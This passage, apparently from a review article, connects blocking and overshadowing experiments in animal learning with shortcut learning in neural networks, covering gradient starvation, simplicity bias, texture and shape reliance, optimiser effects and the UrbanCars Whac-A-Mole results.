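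The strongest of Seraganian's own arguments is about the number of test trials. Kamin used a single test trial, while Maes and colleagues averaged over four or more, up to ten in some experiments. Each test trial presents B without the outcome, so it also extinguishes B, which reduces responding in both groups and shrinks the difference between them. Seraganian does not reanalyze the trial-by-trial data, which are public and could show how much this mattered.

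Blocking probably does occur, but a forecast should not assume that it is complete. That assumption is least safe when the cues are alike, because B may already have gained some strength through its resemblance to A. Soto also points out that the idea of a shared prediction error never rested on blocking alone, since overshadowing, conditioned inhibition and overexpectation support it too.

### Training beyond the point where behaviour stops changing

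Blocking also depends on the amount of training with A. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, taught mice that a light came before a sugar pellet and counted how often they put their heads into the food tray. One group had 80 trials with the light and another had 200. By the end of this training, the two groups responded to the light about equally, so 80 trials were enough to bring responding to its ceiling. All the mice then had 80 trials with the light and a white noise together. When the noise came on alone, the mice given 200 light trials showed blocking, responding less than the controls, but those given 80 did not.

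With the cues reversed, the noise blocked the light after either 80 or 200 trials. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that learning can continue after responding has levelled off. They cite an earlier experiment in which fear of a tone and light presented together had reached its maximum, but further pairings with shock still increased fear of each when tested alone.

Behaviour is therefore a poor measure of associative strength once performance is near its ceiling. Two learners can perform equally well while one has a much stronger association with the winning cue, and they could respond differently when an experimenter adds or removes a cue.

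### Extinguishing the winning cue

The strongest evidence that animals learn about a blocked cue comes from Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller's (1999) *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS*. ("CS" stands for conditioned stimulus, psychologists' term for a cue.) They trained rats to expect a shock and measured how much a cue interrupted the rats' drinking. In two-phase blocking, Kamin's procedure, all the trials with A alone come before the trials with A and B. In single-phase blocking, the experimenter mixes the two kinds of trial.

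After training, the experimenters presented A alone, without the shock. Two hundred of these trials weakened single-phase blocking but did not affect two-phase blocking. After 800 trials, two-phase blocking weakened too, and the rats responded to B even though it had not been paired with the shock again. Responding recovered only to the partner of the extinguished cue.

Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, did the same with overshadowing. Each rat in the main groups learned about two pairs of cues, and each pair came before a shock eight times. Each pair combined a flashing light or a high tone with a less salient cue, either white noise or a train of clicks. Some rats then received 216 presentations of the winning cue from one pair, without a shock, over four days. Others received the same number of presentations of the winning cue from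 the other pair. The experimenters tested every rat on the losing cue from the first pair by timing how long the rat took to complete five seconds of drinking while the cue was on.

The rats given extinction with the other pair's winning cue showed the usual overshadowing. Those given extinction with the losing cue's own partner took significantly longer to drink, which means they feared the losing cue more. Both groups had equally long extinction, so extinction in general cannot explain the difference.

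In a second experiment, Denniston and colleagues tested whether the losing cue could make rats fear another cue. They played a low tone just before the losing cue, without any shock, and later measured the rats' fear of the tone. The rats feared the tone much more if the winning cue had first gone through extinction, so the losing cue had become an effective signal of shock.

Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001), in *Recovery from the overexpectation effect*, found a similar recovery after overexpectation, in which two separately trained cues lose strength when they appear together. Extinguishing one cue restored the rats' fear of the other.

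Other laboratories have obtained the opposite result. Peter Holland ran seven experiments in which rats learned about food, and extinguishing the winning cue either reduced responding to the losing one or made no difference. Denniston and colleagues list several more failures. Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres found no recovery from either blocking or overshadowing. Two groups that taught rats to avoid a taste also found no recovery, and in one of these experiments the response to the blocked taste fell.

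### Attempts to explain the conflict

Denniston and colleagues suggest that Rauhut and colleagues may have failed because their winning cue was unusual. The cue was a two-minute pause in the white noise and fan that normally ran in the background. Rats may have stopped noticing the pause after a few repetitions, before its association with shock had weakened much. Responding to the cue later recovered, which supports this explanation.

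Too little extinction could also explain the failure, but only if the number of presentations matters more than their total length. Recovery from blocking occurred after 800 extinction trials but not after 200, and Rauhut and colleagues used only 102 presentations in their overshadowing experiment. Those presentations lasted two minutes each, however, for a total of 204 minutes, while the 216 ten-second presentations that Denniston and colleagues used totaled 36 minutes.

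Denniston and colleagues propose a different explanation for Holland's results. A rat that has learned about A and B together may respond to B alone only because B resembles the pair. Extinguishing A makes the pair a less effective signal, which would also weaken the response to B. They acknowledge that their own experiments did not control for this effect, but it would have worked against their result, which was a stronger response to B. An association between A and B might have a similar effect, so that the extinction of A spreads to B.

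None of these explanations covers every failure, and Denniston and colleagues conclude only that some detail of the procedure must be responsible. They cite 14 demonstrations of recovery from various kinds of cue competition. Ralph Miller, who helped to develop the theory that these recoveries support, is an author of eight. The other six include experiments on rats and on people's judgements of cause, so more than one laboratory has found the effect. But the evidence is not yet enough to predict whether the losing cue will recover in a new procedure.

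### Failure to learn or failure to express

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats blocking and overshadowing as failures to learn. A reduces the prediction error, so B gains little strength, and later training with A alone cannot change B's strength. The rule therefore fits the experiments in which responding to B did not change after A was extinguished, but conflicts with those in which it recovered.

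Under Miller's theory, the comparator hypothesis, the animal does learn about B but fails to express what it has learned. Cues do not compete for a shared error. Each association grows according to the salience of its members and how closely they occur in time and space, as in the theories that came before Rescorla and Wagner. After training with A and B, the animal has three associations:

- B with the outcome (link 1)
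- B with A (link 2)
- A with the outcome (link 3)

When B appears alone at the test, link 1 brings the outcome to mind directly. B also brings the outcome to mind indirectly, through A, and the strength of this route is the strength of link 2 multiplied by the strength of link 3. The animal responds to B only to the extent that the direct route is stronger than the indirect one.

For example, suppose link 1 is 0.8, link 2 is 0.7 and link 3 is 1, and the response equals the direct route minus the indirect one. The response to B is then 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.1. If extinction reduces only link 3, to 0.1, the response rises to 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.73, even though the animal's association between B and the outcome has not changed.

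This resembles unmasking because B takes control without gaining strength. In the cow classifier, however, the background outweighs the fence only while both contribute to the score, so removing the background is enough to let the fence determine the output. In these experiments, the response to B is weak even when the experimenter tests B without A. Under the comparator hypothesis, the animal's memory of A suppresses the response to B, so withholding A would not be enough. The animal would have to learn that A no longer predicts the outcome.

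Reminders provide more evidence that blocked associations exist. *Blocking as a retrieval failure* describes how researchers blocked rats' fear of a light, then tried to reactivate it between training and test, using the shock, the light itself and the apparatus as reminders. None of these reminders pairs the light with the shock again, so any recovery of the fear would have to draw on something the rats had already learned.

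However, Denniston and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams that the original comparator hypothesis had trouble explaining. Rats learned about a blocked cue together with a new one. If the rats had a strong but hidden association between the blocked cue and the shock, it should have interfered with the response to the new cue. It did not, which is what the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts for a cue with little strength. Denniston and colleagues therefore extended their hypothesis so that a cue is less able to suppress others when it is itself suppressed.

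### Changing the strength of an absent cue

The recoveries can also be reconciled with failure to learn if animals can learn about B while it is absent. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule does not allow this. In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman changed it so that a cue's salience becomes negative when the cue is absent but one of its former partners is present. For an absent cue *j*, the change in strength is

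ΔVⱼ = −αⱼ′β(λ − ΣV)

where αⱼ′ is a positive number and ΣV is the summed strength of the cues that are present. The minus sign makes an absent cue change in the opposite direction from the cues that are present.

The learner from the previous section has strengths of 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. If αⱼ′ is half of each cue's usual salience and the designer presents A alone without the outcome, the first error is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. A loses 0.18, while B gains 0.045 and C gains 0.015. B gains three times as much as C because it is three times as salient. By the time A reaches zero, B has risen to 0.45 and C to 0.15 without any rewarded trials. Under the original rule, neither B nor C would have changed.

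Under the modified rule, if the designer withholds A and continues to reward B and C together, B and C still rise to 0.75 and 0.25, but A falls from 0.60 to 0.15 because it is absent while its two partners gain strength. A would therefore have much less influence if it returned. Ordinary gradient descent does not weaken an absent cue in this way if the cue's input is zero, but it could if the input were negative.

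Human judgements fit the modified rule reasonably well. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes an experiment by Chapman in which people saw two pairs of cues, each followed by an outcome. They then saw one cue from the first pair with the outcome and one cue from the second pair without it. Afterwards, they rated the absent cue from the first pair as a poorer predictor than the absent cue from the second. The modified rule explains this because the first absent cue should lose strength and the second should gain it. The comparison does not show whether both ratings changed or only one.

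Rats with extensive training showed a different pattern. In *When more is less*, Pineño, Urushihara and Miller (2006) trained rats on A and B together, then gave them more pairings of A with the outcome. The modified rule predicts that B loses strength and blocking increases, but long additional training reduced blocking.

Denniston and colleagues designed their last experiment to distinguish the modified rule from the comparator hypothesis. Rats learned about cues A and B together, so that A overshadowed B, and then about B together with a new cue, N. Some rats next met A alone 216 times, while others only spent the same time in the chamber. The experimenters used a buzzer instead of a shock until the end of training, because cues that already signal something frightening are harder to change afterwards. They then paired the buzzer with a shock and tested N.

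Rats that had only sat in the chamber feared N, so B had not blocked it. Rats that had been exposed to A alone feared N much less. Extinguishing A seems to have let B suppress fear of N retrospectively. The modified rule predicts no change in N, because A and N had never appeared together. A theory by Dickinson and Burke, in which an animal strengthens the association between a cue and an outcome when it recalls both at once, also fails to predict the result. The extended comparator hypothesis does predict it.

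The experiment had no control group that received extinction of an unrelated cue, so the extinction of A might have spread directly to N. Denniston and colleagues consider this unlikely because extinction had not spread to other cues in their earlier experiments. If they are right, removing a proxy can both release another proxy and weaken the core feature, even when the learner never encountered the first proxy and the core feature together.

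### Learned inattention and salient cues

In a theory that Nicholas Mackintosh published in 1975, blocking makes a cue harder to learn about later, whereas in the accounts so far it leaves later learning largely unaffected. When an animal already expects a shock after A, adding B doesn't change the outcome, so the animal learns to ignore B. If B later becomes useful, the animal must start paying attention to it again before it can learn much about it.

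In one task, people learn to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms. After one symptom has blocked another, they learn less about the blocked symptom when it later appears with a new disease than they do about an equally familiar symptom that was never blocked. This is a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which keeps salience fixed, and for the version that lets the associative strengths of absent cues change.

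Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, review evidence that salience changes with experience. Untrained rats rear up towards a light or touch the bulb when it comes on. They do this less if the light repeatedly comes on with no consequence, and more if food follows it. Sosa and Treviño call the part of salience that comes from experience "acquired salience", and argue that it affects competition between cues just as physical intensity does.

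Learned inattention is unlikely to explain every case of blocking, though. In *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002) trained rabbits to blink at a signal and concluded that inattention did not cause the blocking they observed. They took their results as indirect support for error correction.

Highly salient cues are harder to block. Soto cites experiments by Hall and colleagues in which blocking was weaker when B was more salient than A, and by LoLordo and colleagues in which a light did not readily block fear of a tone. The mice that needed 200 trials before a light blocked a noise may be another example. In some experiments, A also lost some control over behaviour when a very salient B was added.

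The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain this resistance. In the earlier blocking example, B had half of A's salience, and five trials with A alone blocked 83% of what B would otherwise have gained. If B has twice A's salience, its strength ends at 0.11, compared with 0.67 without the pretraining. The more salient B ends up stronger, but the pretraining still blocks 83% of its learning. Soto suggests that a very salient B draws attention away from A, so that A predicts less of the outcome than it would alone, which would leave a larger error from which B could learn.

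### Which cue takes over, and how soon

The accounts make different forecasts for a losing cue, B, depending on what the designer does with A:

| Account | If A is extinguished alone | If A is withheld and rewarded training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn (Rescorla–Wagner) | B stays as it was | B gains strength at the rate its salience allows |
| Failure to express (comparator hypothesis) | B takes control without new training, perhaps only after hundreds of trials with A | B stays suppressed at first, then takes control as its links with A weaken |
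| Revaluation of absent cues (Van Hamme and Wasserman) | B gains strength as A loses it | B gains strength at its usual rate while A loses some |
| Learned inattention (Mackintosh) | B stays as it was | B gains strength slowly until the learner attends to it again |

Learned inattention can change which cue wins as well as how long it takes to win. In the earlier example of the late fence, B had no strength when the designer withheld A, but it soon overtook C, the core feature, and ended at 0.64 against C's 0.36. Suppose instead that the learner came to ignore B while A blocked it, so that B's salience fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the same as C's. B and C would then each gain half of the missing 0.86. B would end at 0.43 and C at 0.57, and C would stay ahead unless B regained its salience.

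The accounts also disagree about whether a blocked cue gains as much strength as a new one. Suppose A has completely blocked B, and the designer then replaces A with a new cue, N, with the same salience B originally had. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, B and N both start with no strength, so each should gain half of the missing prediction. Under learned inattention, N should gain more. If B's salience has fallen to a third of its original value, N would gain three quarters and B one quarter.

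Under the comparator hypothesis, B has a hidden advantage because the learner already associates it with the outcome. How much this helps depends on whether the designer only withheld A or also extinguished it. After enough extinction, B should control behaviour before the learner has had any rewarded trials with N. Williams's rats did not go through this extinction, and the blocked cue did not stop the new one from gaining control of their behaviour.

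## Which of the remaining cues a deep network learns most readily

All these forecasts depend on how salient each remaining cue is. Kamin measured salience in rats by training them on each cue alone and counting the pairings they needed. In a linear model, salience is the square of a feature's size, so a designer can calculate it. But a deep network builds its own features out of pixels or words, and "fence" and "animal shape" have no obvious size in the input, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell which cue it will learn most readily. They started by asking why one cue slows the learning of another.

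### Gradient starvation

Suppose a classifier with two classes adds up its cues into a score for the correct class, and trains on cross-entropy loss. Every cue present then gains strength in proportion to its salience and to a shared factor:

1 / (1 + exp(ΣV))

This is the probability the classifier still gives to the wrong class. It is 0.5 when the score is 0, 0.12 when the score is 2 and 0.0067 when the score is 5. So once the classifier can use one cue to classify an example confidently, that example provides almost no gradient for learning anything else.

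In the running example, A and C have saliences of 0.30 and 0.05. If C is the only cue, it reaches a strength of 1 after about 54 training steps. If A is always present too, C takes about 3,150 steps, because by then A has a strength of 6 and the factor has fallen below 0.001. If the designer then withholds A, the score drops from 7 to 1 and the network learns C about 300 times faster.

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example contains one cue and only some contain a second. Neither cue appears in the other class, so each is perfect evidence of the first class. If a tenth of the examples contain the second cue, its strength is at most a tenth of the first one's. Suppose training stops when the first cue alone gives 99.99% confidence, which takes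 a strength of about 9.2. The second cue then has a strength of at most 0.92, and an example containing only that cue gets at most 72% confidence.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network classified the altered photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of untouched ones right, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to frequency, since the brightness cue was in every picture and whiskers were not. But brightness is also much easier to compute than whiskers, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

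In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their weights. In a small demonstration, a network separated two crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did several standard remedies or a switch to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

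Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy penalises large scores, which keeps the shared factor from vanishing. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network given only grey digits. The penalised network had learned the colour as well as the digits, since it got only 9.4% right on coloured images with no digit. This suggests that starvation had held back learning of the digits. However, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods they compared on the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

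### What depth adds

In a linear model with one layer, a cue's growth depends on its salience and the error but not on the strength it already has. This changes with a second layer. Let cue *i* have size *sᵢ* and pass through two weights in turn, so that its strength is the product of its size and both weights. If the two weights start equal, gradient descent on squared error gives

dVᵢ/dt ∝ sᵢVᵢ(λ − ΣV)

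The gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so a cue that is already strong grows faster. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found the same pattern in the score of a nonlinear network, and noted that Andrew Saxe and colleagues had derived it for linear networks. With *N* layers of weights, the score grows at a rate proportional to its current value raised to the power 2 − 2/*N*, multiplied by the input's size raised to the power 2/*N*. Adding layers therefore makes growth depend more on a cue's current strength and less on its size.

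B's advantage over C is larger in the two-layer model than in a one-layer model. B is three times as salient as C, so in a one-layer model that starts from zero, B ends with 0.75 of the prediction and C with 0.25. In the two-layer model, if both start at a strength of 0.001, B ends with about 0.95 and C with about 0.05.

Depth also helps a cue with a head start. In the late fence example, the learner trained on A and C, then B joined, then the designer withheld A. With one layer, B overtook C and ended ahead by 0.64 to 0.36. With two layers and the same starting strengths, C had reached only 0.017 when the designer withheld A, but this was 17 times B's strength, and C ended ahead by about 0.56 to 0.44. In deeper networks, the remaining cue that was strongest before the removal is more likely to stay ahead after retraining. This pattern holds generally, though the margin depends on the starting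 strengths.

However, the calculation gives each cue its own route through the network. In a fully connected linear network, two perfectly redundant cues share all their routes, and when the initial weights are small, they still contribute to the prediction in a ratio of three to one at any depth. Real networks fall between these two cases because their nonlinear units respond to only some inputs, which lets different cues use partly separate routes.

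### Simple cues against complex ones

Before training any networks, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. They built data in which each coordinate alone could identify the class. Along the simplest coordinate, one straight cut separated the two classes. Along the others, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, which take four or six cuts to separate.

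The experiment tested which features a trained network used by shuffling one feature's values among the examples and measuring the drop in accuracy. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

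Shah and colleagues then made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The researchers judged the digit to be the simpler cue by analogy, without counting the straight pieces needed to tell a car from a truck.

The networks used only a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even when seven-band features that were always right were also available. Their test accuracy stayed at about 94 to 95%. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the simple feature's errors should eventually have moved the networks to the seven-band features. But training accuracy was 98 to 99.9%, so the networks had probably memorised most of the examples the simple feature got wrong, which would have removed the errors needed to drive the change.

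Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this extreme preference also arises in a much broader family of datasets. If the features are independent given the class and exactly one of them linearly separates the classes, then under some technical conditions a very wide network with one hidden layer converges to relying on that feature alone, however many other useful features there are.

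Training may even weaken the neglected features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) tracks a standard image network as it learns a similar set of digits and photographs. The network relies on the digits, and there is some evidence that it loses the random features it had at the start. If so, a trained network would begin with fewer features useful for learning a complex cue than a new one would.

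### Ranking equally predictive cues

Forecasting which cue a network will adopt next requires a ranking of all the remaining cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) obtained one with a method based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which patients sort cards by colour, shape or number. The training images were simple figures whose colour, size, shape and orientation each identified the class perfectly. The test images combined the cues in every possible way, so a small blue triangle might belong to one class by its size, another by its colour and a third by its shape. The network's answer showed which cue it was using.

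Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network ten times each, from different random starts. All of them classified almost entirely by colour. A plain layered network and a vision transformer did no better than chance on the other three cues, which were scale, shape and orientation. A 20-layer convolutional network also made some use of those cues, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although the preference was less extreme.

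They also repeated the experiment with the winning cue randomised from the start. Scale replaced colour, gender replaced ethnicity, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same. These networks were trained from scratch, so the result shows the effect of salience without any influence from training history.

One explanation of the ranking is how large a network must be to learn each cue by itself with under 1% training error. The smallest network that could do so had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, while a network with 273,000 still failed to reach that threshold for orientation. This order matches the observed ranking exactly.

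The other measure was how far the researchers could randomly shift a trained network's weights before retraining led to a different cue. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had relied on another cue drifted towards colour. The measure correctly ranked colour first, but it wrongly ranked shape second, with scale third. This error matters because a designer needs to know which cue comes second before removing colour.

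### Availability against predictivity

In real data, a more available cue is often less reliable. Hermann and colleagues varied availability and reliability separately by generating data from two hidden features and scaling one up. Some use of a shortcut is rational if it carries real information, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They counted a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only where it exceeded that classifier's.

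When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. They also relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time if it was 64 times as large as the core feature. The bias increased with the depth of the network and was weak in linear networks. The weak bias in linear networks fits the linear rule, under which salience affects only the speed of learning if the two cues sometimes disagree. Hermann and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer linear network has no such bias, while the equivalent network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, favours the larger of two equally predictive features.

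In images, a feature can be large in the sense that it covers more pixels. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and a standard network favoured whichever shape was bigger. When the circle had four times the availability of the square, the network could rely more on the circle even though it was less predictive. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds as shortcuts. In photographs of birds, making the bird larger, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

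### Revised measurements of texture and shape

For several years, the best-known claim about visual salience was that image networks are biased towards texture over shape. The evidence came from pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture also filled the background, which gave it more area, and that it contained pieces of shape. They add that the more salient cue can determine the network's answer in such a conflict even if the network depends little on that cue in ordinary pictures.

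Instead of setting cues against each other, they suppressed one at a time. Smoothing reduced texture, conversion to grey removed colour, and cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted shape. A coarse grid mainly disrupted the overall outline, and a fine grid also disrupted local parts. The figures show what percentage of the original accuracy remained:

| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
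|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Local shape mattered far more than texture. When local shape was disrupted, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy, while the one with modern training lost only 38%. The two have the same architecture, so training also affects how much a network relies on a cue.

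If accuracy survives the suppression of texture, the result is ambiguous, because the network may never have used texture, or other cues may have been enough to replace it. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Suppression is still useful for forecasting because it shows how well the network can do with the remaining cues before any retraining, and unmasking depends on this. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and almost nil with only colour.

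Colour ranked last in ordinary photographs but first in the simple figures, probably because it identified the class perfectly in the figures and seldom does so in photographs. The ranking also varies by field, as medical networks depended more on colour and networks for satellite images depended more on texture.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine texture is the core feature, such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. They split each image into frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks made most of their decisions from a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers deleted those frequencies from both training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40%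 on images with added fog.

The gain on ordinary images means that the deleted frequencies had kept the networks from using better information, as in Shah and colleagues' artificial data. After the deletion, the networks used a wider range of higher frequencies instead of relying on one new band. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects, so low frequencies are not a harmful shortcut in every task.

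### How the optimiser changes the preference

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. In a linear model, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the gradient's sign would make a cue's strength grow in proportion to its size instead of its size squared. The ratio of B's strength to C's would fall from 3:1 to about 1.7:1, with final strengths of 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

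In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that on one kind of artificial data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary from one feature, while its sign-based version learns a bent boundary from two. They also trained small networks on digits with a corner patch whose colour gave away the class. When the patch colours were swapped at test, accuracy was 66.6% after plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, and 86% after Adam.

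The effect was smaller on pictures that paired digits with cars and trucks, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time. On the worst-performing group of images, accuracy was 0.8% with gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on that group rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. Adam had produced better features for the vehicles, but before this retraining the network still relied mainly on the digit.

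This helps reconcile the finding with others that seem to contradict it. Adam did not help in the crescent example of Pezeshki and colleagues, and Şirin and colleagues reached similar conclusions with different optimisers. Scimeca and colleagues used Adam for two of their networks and gradient descent for the third, and colour was the leading cue in all three. The optimiser seems to affect how far the leading cue dominates more than which cue leads. A designer who trains with Adam should therefore expect the second cue to already be stronger when the leading one is removed.

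### Measuring salience before training

The claim that networks learn the simplest cue is circular if "simplest" only means whichever cue the network learned. Some definitions of simplicity have this problem. Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions in the input, which a researcher has to find in a trained network. Şirin and colleagues identify a low-frequency shortcut partly by the improvement after it is deleted. These definitions are useful for diagnosis, but researchers can't use them to predict which cue a network will learn next.

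Other measures avoid this circularity because researchers can take them before the cues compete. The closest to Kamin's method is the time a network needs to learn each cue alone. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks neglected symbols in favour of a lower-level cue when both were present. When networks were trained on each cue separately, they needed by far the most passes through the data to learn the symbols, and fewer than 100 to learn any other cue. Another measure can be taken before the network is trained. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks given two equally predictive cues typically came to rely on the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network.

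| Measure | What a researcher needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces in the boundary (Shah and colleagues) | Artificial data with known boundaries | Identified the winning feature, even against more predictive ones |
| Smallest network that learns the cue (Scimeca and colleagues) | Separate labels for each cue | Matched the order of all four cues |
| Time to learn the cue alone (*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*) | Separate labels for each cue | The slowest cue was the neglected one |
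| Readability in an untrained network (Hermann and Lampinen) | Separate labels for each cue | Usually identified the winner of a pair |
| Area in the image (Hermann and colleagues) | The cue's location | Identified the winner of an equally predictive pair |

The smallest-network measure has the best record of predicting which remaining cue a network will adopt, because it also correctly ordered the cues below the winner, with scale next after colour. But that record covers only four cues in one dataset, and a random ordering would match one time in 24. The researchers also calculated the measure after seeing the networks' preferences, although the calculation doesn't use them.

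All five measures describe a cue on its own or in a new network. In a network that has already been trained, especially a deep one, a cue's existing strength could give it a head start that outweighs a difference in salience. The measures also rank only the cues that someone thought to test. In the face experiment, ethnicity, gender and age together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on the original task, so Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the networks were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled.

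## Removing one shortcut at a time from image and text classifiers

When a network relies on two shortcuts, removing one can make it do worse on images where the other is misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. To study it, they built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car in front of a background, with another object to the right. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, so most urban cars appear in places like alleys, next to things like fire hydrants, and most country cars appear in places like forest roads, next to cows or horses. Each cue mismatches the car independently of the other,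 so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

Li and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when the background, the object or both matched the wrong kind of car. They also tested methods that remove a shortcut by using a label for it, and gave these methods labels for only one of the two shortcuts:

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
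|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Separate output layer for each background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Images resampled to balance backgrounds | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Separate output layer for each object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Images resampled to balance objects | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Removing either shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the remaining shortcut, but a larger loss doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance. In the ordinary network, the loss from a misleading object was 11 points when the background was right and 54 points when the background was already wrong. After training removed the background shortcut, the loss from a misleading object was 27 or 36 points, between those two values. The object may therefore have had the same influence all along, with the background hiding it in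 most images. For a misleading background, the same comparison gives a range of 15 to 58 points, and only the loss of 60.2 points is outside it, by a small margin.

In the table, removing just one shortcut also raised accuracy when both cues were misleading, from about 28% after ordinary training to between 31% and 70%.

Some methods try to find the shortcut without labels. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the images it misclassifies as ones where a shortcut was misleading, and gives those images more weight when training a second network. The length of the brief training changed which shortcut the method reduced. With one pass through the data, the accuracy lost to a misleading background shrank to 8.1 points, while the accuracy lost to a misleading object grew to 13.3. With two passes, the losses were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. After one pass,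 the first network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of images and the object on 60.6%, so its mistakes mostly identified misleading backgrounds. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The two cues are equally predictive, so the background was probably more salient.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

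They then retrained only the network's final layer on altered images. Repainting the training images in random artistic styles made texture less useful and reduced the loss of accuracy on stylised test images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 after ordinary retraining of the same layer. Replacing the backgrounds had the same effect on cartons.

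This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs of cartons. Across all 1,000 classes, adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points after ordinary retraining, 25.9 after the style changes and 25.0 after the background changes. Li and colleagues suggest that the repainting used to remove another shortcut keeps the watermark or even makes it stand out more.

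They had more success treating all the known shortcuts together. Their method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

### An additive rule for misleading cues

Alavi derives a rule that predicts which images a classifier will get wrong after the designer removes some of its shortcuts. It applies to a linear model in which the cues make their mistakes independently and the designer fully randomises each removed shortcut. For an image whose core feature points to the correct label, the margin is

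core + remaining shortcuts that favour the correct label − remaining shortcuts that favour the wrong label

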